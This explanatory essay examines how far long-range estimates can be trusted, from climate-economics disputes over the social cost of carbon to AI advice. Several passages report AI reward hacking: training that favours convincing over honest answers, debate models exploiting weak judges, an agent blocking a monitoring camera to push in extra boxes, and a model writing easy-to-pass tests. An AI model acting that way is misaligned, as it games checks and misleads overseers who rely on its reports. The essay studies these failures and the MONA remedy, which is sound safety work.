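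AI judges also have biases. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that recent models tested on real research tasks preferred their own output to better work by humans. An AI system should therefore not grade its own estimate, and a different model with similar training may have similar preferences.

### What happens when approval becomes the goal

Developers often train AI systems to give the kinds of answer that people or other models rate highly. If a question is about next month, developers can later compare the ratings with what happened, but for a question about 2126 they have only the ratings.

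Suppose a system can answer such a question in two ways. It can tell a clear story that ends in a gain of 3%, which evaluators approve 70% of the time, or give a range from −2% to 5% with a list of unknowns, which they approve 40% of the time. Training will favor the clear story even if the range is the honest answer, because the reward depends on how convincing the answer is, not on whether it is true. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

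Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge does more harm in training by accepting a bad answer than by rejecting a good one, because doing so teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. In their tests, letting a model defend its answer without a critic made judges more likely to agree with the answer, whether or not it was right.

Researchers have already observed this problem in mathematics, where answers are known. Wells and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker AI judge. The models became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Debate may still be better than the usual methods, since Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models exploited the reward less with debate than with a standard form of training on AI ratings.

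Even a reward based on real outcomes can have side effects. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded a forecasting model only for correct answers, its stated probabilities became so unreliable that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence. When they rewarded it only with a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Combining the two rewards worked best. They could discover this because they had questions with known outcomes, which a developer training a system on estimates for 2126 would not have.

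## Whether to act on estimates that cannot be validated

None of these checks can validate an estimate for 2126, but the government in the example still has to decide whether to build the project. Economists have long argued over the same problem with climate models. Some think a government should use the best estimate it has, whatever its faults, and others think it should set policy without one.

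### Pindyck's case against the models

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck called climate-economy models "close to useless" for analyzing policy. His main complaint was that they create an illusion of knowledge. A modeler can get almost any social cost of carbon, from a few dollars to several hundred, by choosing the discount rate and the damage function. Officials then treat the result as science because a computer produced it, even though it depends on the modeler's opinions.

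In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, an early version of a 2017 article, Pindyck (2015) argued that drawing the uncertain parameters at random achieves nothing, because nobody knows the right equations or the right probability distributions, and distributions with the same mean and variance can give very different answers.

Some of Pindyck's criticism goes too far. He thought the choice of model hardly mattered, because anyone who picks a discount rate has more or less picked the social cost of carbon, but discounting explained only a quarter of the variation in the estimates that Moore and colleagues compared. He also wrote that we can learn nothing about catastrophes from the models. Modelers have since added some catastrophes, and Cai describes a version of DICE in which five interacting tipping points raise the initial social cost of carbon almost eightfold. But the chances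 of tipping came from experts' judgment, so the result partly supports Pindyck.

### Asking experts about catastrophe

Pindyck proposed asking climate scientists and economists directly how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Analysts did something similar in the Cold War, when they had no data on nuclear war but still had to judge the value of arms control. Pindyck's example concerns world output 50 years from now:

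| Fall in output | Chance | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| No catastrophe | 65% | 0% |

The expected loss is 7.5% of output. The social cost of carbon is then roughly

present value of avoiding the loss / tons of emissions that people must cut to avoid it

Pindyck did not specify the other numbers. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and grows by 2% a year, the loss starts in 50 years and is permanent, and cutting a trillion tons would prevent it. The result is $56 per ton at a discount rate of 5%, $138 at 4% and $455 at 3%. Lowering the rate from 5% to 3% multiplies the result by about eight, compared with less than three in DICE-2023. With these assumptions, the simple method is even more sensitive to the discount rate than the models Pindyck criticized.

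When an estimate comes from a survey of experts, a reader can see at once what the answer depends on, but the experts' probabilities are as hard to check as a damage function. Pindyck published such a survey in 2019. The answers implied a social cost of carbon of $200 or more per ton, but only $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept the experts who were most confident.

Pindyck called the models close to useless, but wanted governments to act without waiting. He compared emission cuts to insurance, and saw a case for starting with a carbon tax at the US government's model-based figure, which was $21 or $33 per ton at the time, and adjusting it later.

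### Every decision implies a number

John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended the models in the same journal symposium as Pindyck's later paper. One argument for their side is that a government can't avoid putting a value on emissions. If it rejects a rule solely because cutting emissions would cost $40 a ton, it is acting as if a ton does less than $40 of harm.

Without an official estimate of the social cost of carbon, each agency will use its own, often without realizing it. Suppose one agency orders cuts that cost $200 a ton while another refuses cuts that cost $20. Moving one ton of cuts from the first agency to the second would save $180 and leave total emissions unchanged, whatever the real social cost of carbon is. So even a wrong estimate can prevent waste if every agency uses it.

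Defenders also point out that experts have models in their heads, which other people can't criticize until someone writes them down. Nordhaus could trace how each revision to his 1992 equations changed the social cost of carbon, which nobody could do with an expert's hunch from 1992.

A government does not always need a precise figure. Bilal and Stock (2025), in *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change*, cite recent estimates of $100 to $240 per ton and argue that the range, though wide, is high enough to justify many of the policies that governments have considered. A policy that costs $30 per ton is justified anywhere in that range, but the models are little help in deciding on one that costs $150, which is justified at $240 but not at $100.

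### The official American figure

In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled on fuel-economy standards that the government had set without counting any benefit from lower carbon emissions. The judges accepted that estimates of the benefit varied but said it was certainly not zero. A group of federal agencies then ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with several discount rates and in 2010 settled on a central figure of $21 per ton. Newer versions of the models raised this to $33 in 2013, and Pindyck reported $39 in 2015.

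Agencies multiplied the figure by the tons a proposed rule would prevent. For a rule that prevented 10 million tons a year, the annual benefit would be $210 million at $21 per ton and $1.9 billion at $190.

The figure then changed with each administration:

- The first Trump administration cut it to a few dollars by using discount rates of up to 7% and counting only harm within the United States.
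- The Biden administration restored a global figure of $51 in 2021. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a new estimate of $190, with a discount rate of 2%.
- On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump disbanded the group of agencies and withdrew its estimates. In May the White House budget office told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it.

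That left the federal government without an official figure. In February 2026 the EPA also repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

This history gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The rise from $21 to $190 partly reflects better evidence, and agencies explained their reasons in public documents that anyone could criticize. But the swings between administrations came mostly from choices about discounting and whose losses to count, as one would expect from Pindyck's criticism. Withdrawing the figure still left agencies with a choice of value, because leaving carbon out of a rule's costs and benefits has the same effect on the total as valuing a ton at zero.

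### Setting a target first

Another approach is to choose a limit on warming or emissions and use economics only to find the cheapest way to meet it. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern favor it. They told The Intercept that climate change brings a risk of extreme events whose probabilities nobody can pretend to know. A commission they chaired in 2017 recommended carbon prices of $50 to $100 per ton by 2030. It based those prices on the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, not on an estimate of damage.

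Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Net Zero Carbon Prices*, turned the idea into four steps. A government chooses a year for reaching net zero emissions, chooses a path to that year, estimates the carbon price that would keep emissions on the path for the next decade, and regularly repeats the exercise. For the United States, the price in 2025 came out as follows:

| Target year for net zero | Carbon price in 2025 ($ per ton) |
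|---|---|
| 2060 | 32 |
| 2050 | 52 |
| 2040 | 93 |

This method is easier to check because a government does not need to know the damage at 3 °C. Within a few years, the government can see whether a $52 price has cut emissions as much as the model predicted, and correct the price if it has not.

But someone has to choose the target, and the price is almost three times as high for the earliest target as for the latest. A government that prefers 2040 to 2060 must think the extra cuts are worth the extra cost, which is a judgment about damage even if nobody writes it down. The target method makes the next ten years easier to analyze, but whoever sets the target still has to judge the damage, which is the hardest part.

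Rosen and Guenther (2014), in *The economics of mitigating climate change*, doubted that economists can know even the cost of cutting emissions over 50 to 100 years. Replacing the world's energy system would change technology, so fewer errors would cancel between model runs with and without the replacement than between DICE runs with and without one extra ton of emissions. Rosen and Guenther wanted governments to act anyway, planning backward from the future they want and adjusting every few years. They called this a moral issue, but morality alone doesn't determine whether the target date should be 2040 or 2060.

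*The Climate Question That Economists Cannot Answer*, a Spanish-language summary by the Mexican research group LET, reports on a January 2026 article in *The Atlantic* by Noah Kaufman, the economist who led the 2020 study. Kaufman concludes that the total effects of climate change are unknowable. He thinks economists can't say how much the whole world will lose over centuries, because their models can produce either a catastrophe or a modest loss and give little indication of which to expect. In his view, economists can still help find where the risks are greatest, who bears them and what would reduce them.

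Kaufman also described how both political sides use the estimates. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a report that relied on Nordhaus's work to argue that climate damage would be negligible, although Nordhaus himself supported climate policy. On the other side, central banks had relied on the Kotz study before its retraction. In a comment published by the Salata Institute (2025), a group of economists replied to the administration that their profession overwhelmingly recommends efficient climate policies rather than waiting.

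Politicians can quote an estimate and leave out the criticism of it. Such misuse weakens the defenders' argument that giving an explicit number invites criticism, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

Even without a damage estimate, the ranking of policies depends on the goal. Kaufman (2026) gives the example of replacing coal power with natural gas in *What economists just don't get about climate change*. The switch roughly halves emissions per unit of electricity, is often cheap, and accounted for about two-thirds of the decarbonization of US electricity between 2005 and 2019. But gas plants keep emitting for decades, so the cheapest way to prevent the next ton of emissions may be a poor way to reach zero.

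### When one probability decides

Robust decision-making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts from the admission that nobody knows which model is right. The analyst runs each policy through many models or scenarios, looks for the conditions in which it fails badly, and tries to improve it. Suppose that three models give these net benefits for two policies:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
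|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| Policy B | 4 | 4 | −5 |

Let p be the chance that model 3 is the right one. The expected benefits are

A: 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

B: 4 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 4 − 9p

A is better if 101p is less than 6, or p is below about 5.9%. Someone who puts p at 3% should choose A, and someone who puts it at 10% should choose B. Past cases cannot settle which of them is right, just as they cannot settle the chance of a rare catastrophe.

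One way to choose without p is to pick the policy whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy would have yielded under the same model. B has a regret of 6 if model 1 or 2 is right, and A has a regret of 95 if model 3 is right. These are the greatest regrets for each policy, so this rule selects B.

The rule has two odd properties, though. It would still select B if model 3 had a one in a billion chance of being right, and adding an option that nobody wants can change which policy it selects. Suppose someone proposes a reckless third policy that yields 110, 4 and −200 under models 1, 2 and 3. Under model 1, A now falls short of the best result by 100 and B by 106. These become their greatest regrets, and the reckless policy's greatest regret is 195, so the rule switches from B to A.

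A better response is often to look for another policy. Suppose the analyst finds out why A fails under model 3 and adds a safeguard, giving a policy C that yields 8, 8 and −10. C has a higher expected benefit than A whenever p is above 2.2%, and a higher one than B whenever p is below 44%, so an official who can't tell whether p is 3% or 30% can choose C in either case. C also has the lowest maximum regret of the three policies, at 5.

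Such a policy doesn't always exist. The method also covers only models that somebody has thought of, so a disaster that appears in none of the three columns affects neither the expected benefits nor the regrets.

### What AI estimates can be used for

*Climate Models as Economic Guides*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, accepts models as a source of insight but not as a justification for policy. A similar distinction is useful for AI advice, although it is hard to maintain when officials have to make a decision.

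Comparing similar options is one of the safer uses of these estimates. If an AI system estimates the benefits of three railway routes, the estimates can share one forecast of economic growth, and an error in that forecast will affect them about equally. The ranking may therefore be right even if every total is wrong. An evaluator can also ask the system which assumptions would reverse its advice. In the example above, "choose A, unless model 3 has more than a 6% chance of being right" is much more useful than "choose A", because officials then know what they have to judge.

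Ranking becomes riskier when the system searches through many options. Suppose it evaluates 1,000 projects, none of which would affect output in 2126, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1% of output. On average, the highest estimate will show a gain of about 3.2%, so error alone could produce an estimated gain as large as the 3% in the original example.

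An evaluator should therefore ask how many options the system considered, and shrink the winning estimate. If the true effects of such projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of s, and the errors have a standard deviation of e, both following bell curves, then

best guess of the true effect = estimate × s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 0.5% and e is 1%, the 3% shrinks to 0.6%. Nobody knows s or e for effects a century away, but reporting the unshrunk 3% amounts to assuming that e is zero.

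How much weight an estimate should carry also depends on whether people can undo the decision. A government can reasonably open a short section of railway on a weak estimate, because it can count the passengers and stop if there are too few. An AI system's unvalidated estimate should not be enough to authorize a large act that nobody can reverse. Officials should at least know how bad the result would be under each serious alternative model, and whether a smaller or reversible version would achieve most of the benefit.

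This rule shouldn't automatically favor inaction, because waiting can also do irreversible harm. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit while they debate will warm the planet for centuries. Officials should include "do nothing for ten years" in the table as a policy and estimate its results with the same models.

### Rewarding steps instead of distant outcomes

The problem becomes more serious when an AI system carries out a long plan instead of only advising on one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for results, and the training credits each step with everything that follows:

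credit for a step = reward now + all later rewards

The system can then learn a strategy that earns a high reward for reasons its developers never intended. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed an alternative called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval":

credit for a step = reward now + the overseer's approval of the step

The overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, considers how useful the step is likely to be in the future. But later results don't add to the credit, so the system has no incentive to set up a trick that would benefit it several steps later.

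In one test of MONA, a simulated agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. The developers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected one there. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in others. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. In another test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It learned to write tests that were easy to pass under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

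Under MONA, the overseer has the difficult task of recognizing a good step before seeing its results. If the overseer can't understand why a step is valuable, they won't approve it, and the system learns not to take it. Developers therefore give up some performance, possibly including the unexpected strategies that would make a very capable system worth consulting. The overseer also must not simply approve whatever has earned high rewards before, since that would bring back the incentive to block the camera. And MONA doesn't stop a system from learning to make a single bad step look good, which is a serious weakness when judges often can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

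Developers cannot reward an AI system for the real outcome of a plan that reaches to 2126, because that outcome has not happened yet. They could reward the system for the outcome that a model predicts, but it might then learn to exploit the model's errors over many steps. MONA reduces that danger by limiting the system to steps that an overseer would approve in advance, but it does not correct the overseer's own forecast. If the overseer wrongly believes that people will still need a railway in a hundred years, the system will still learn to build it.
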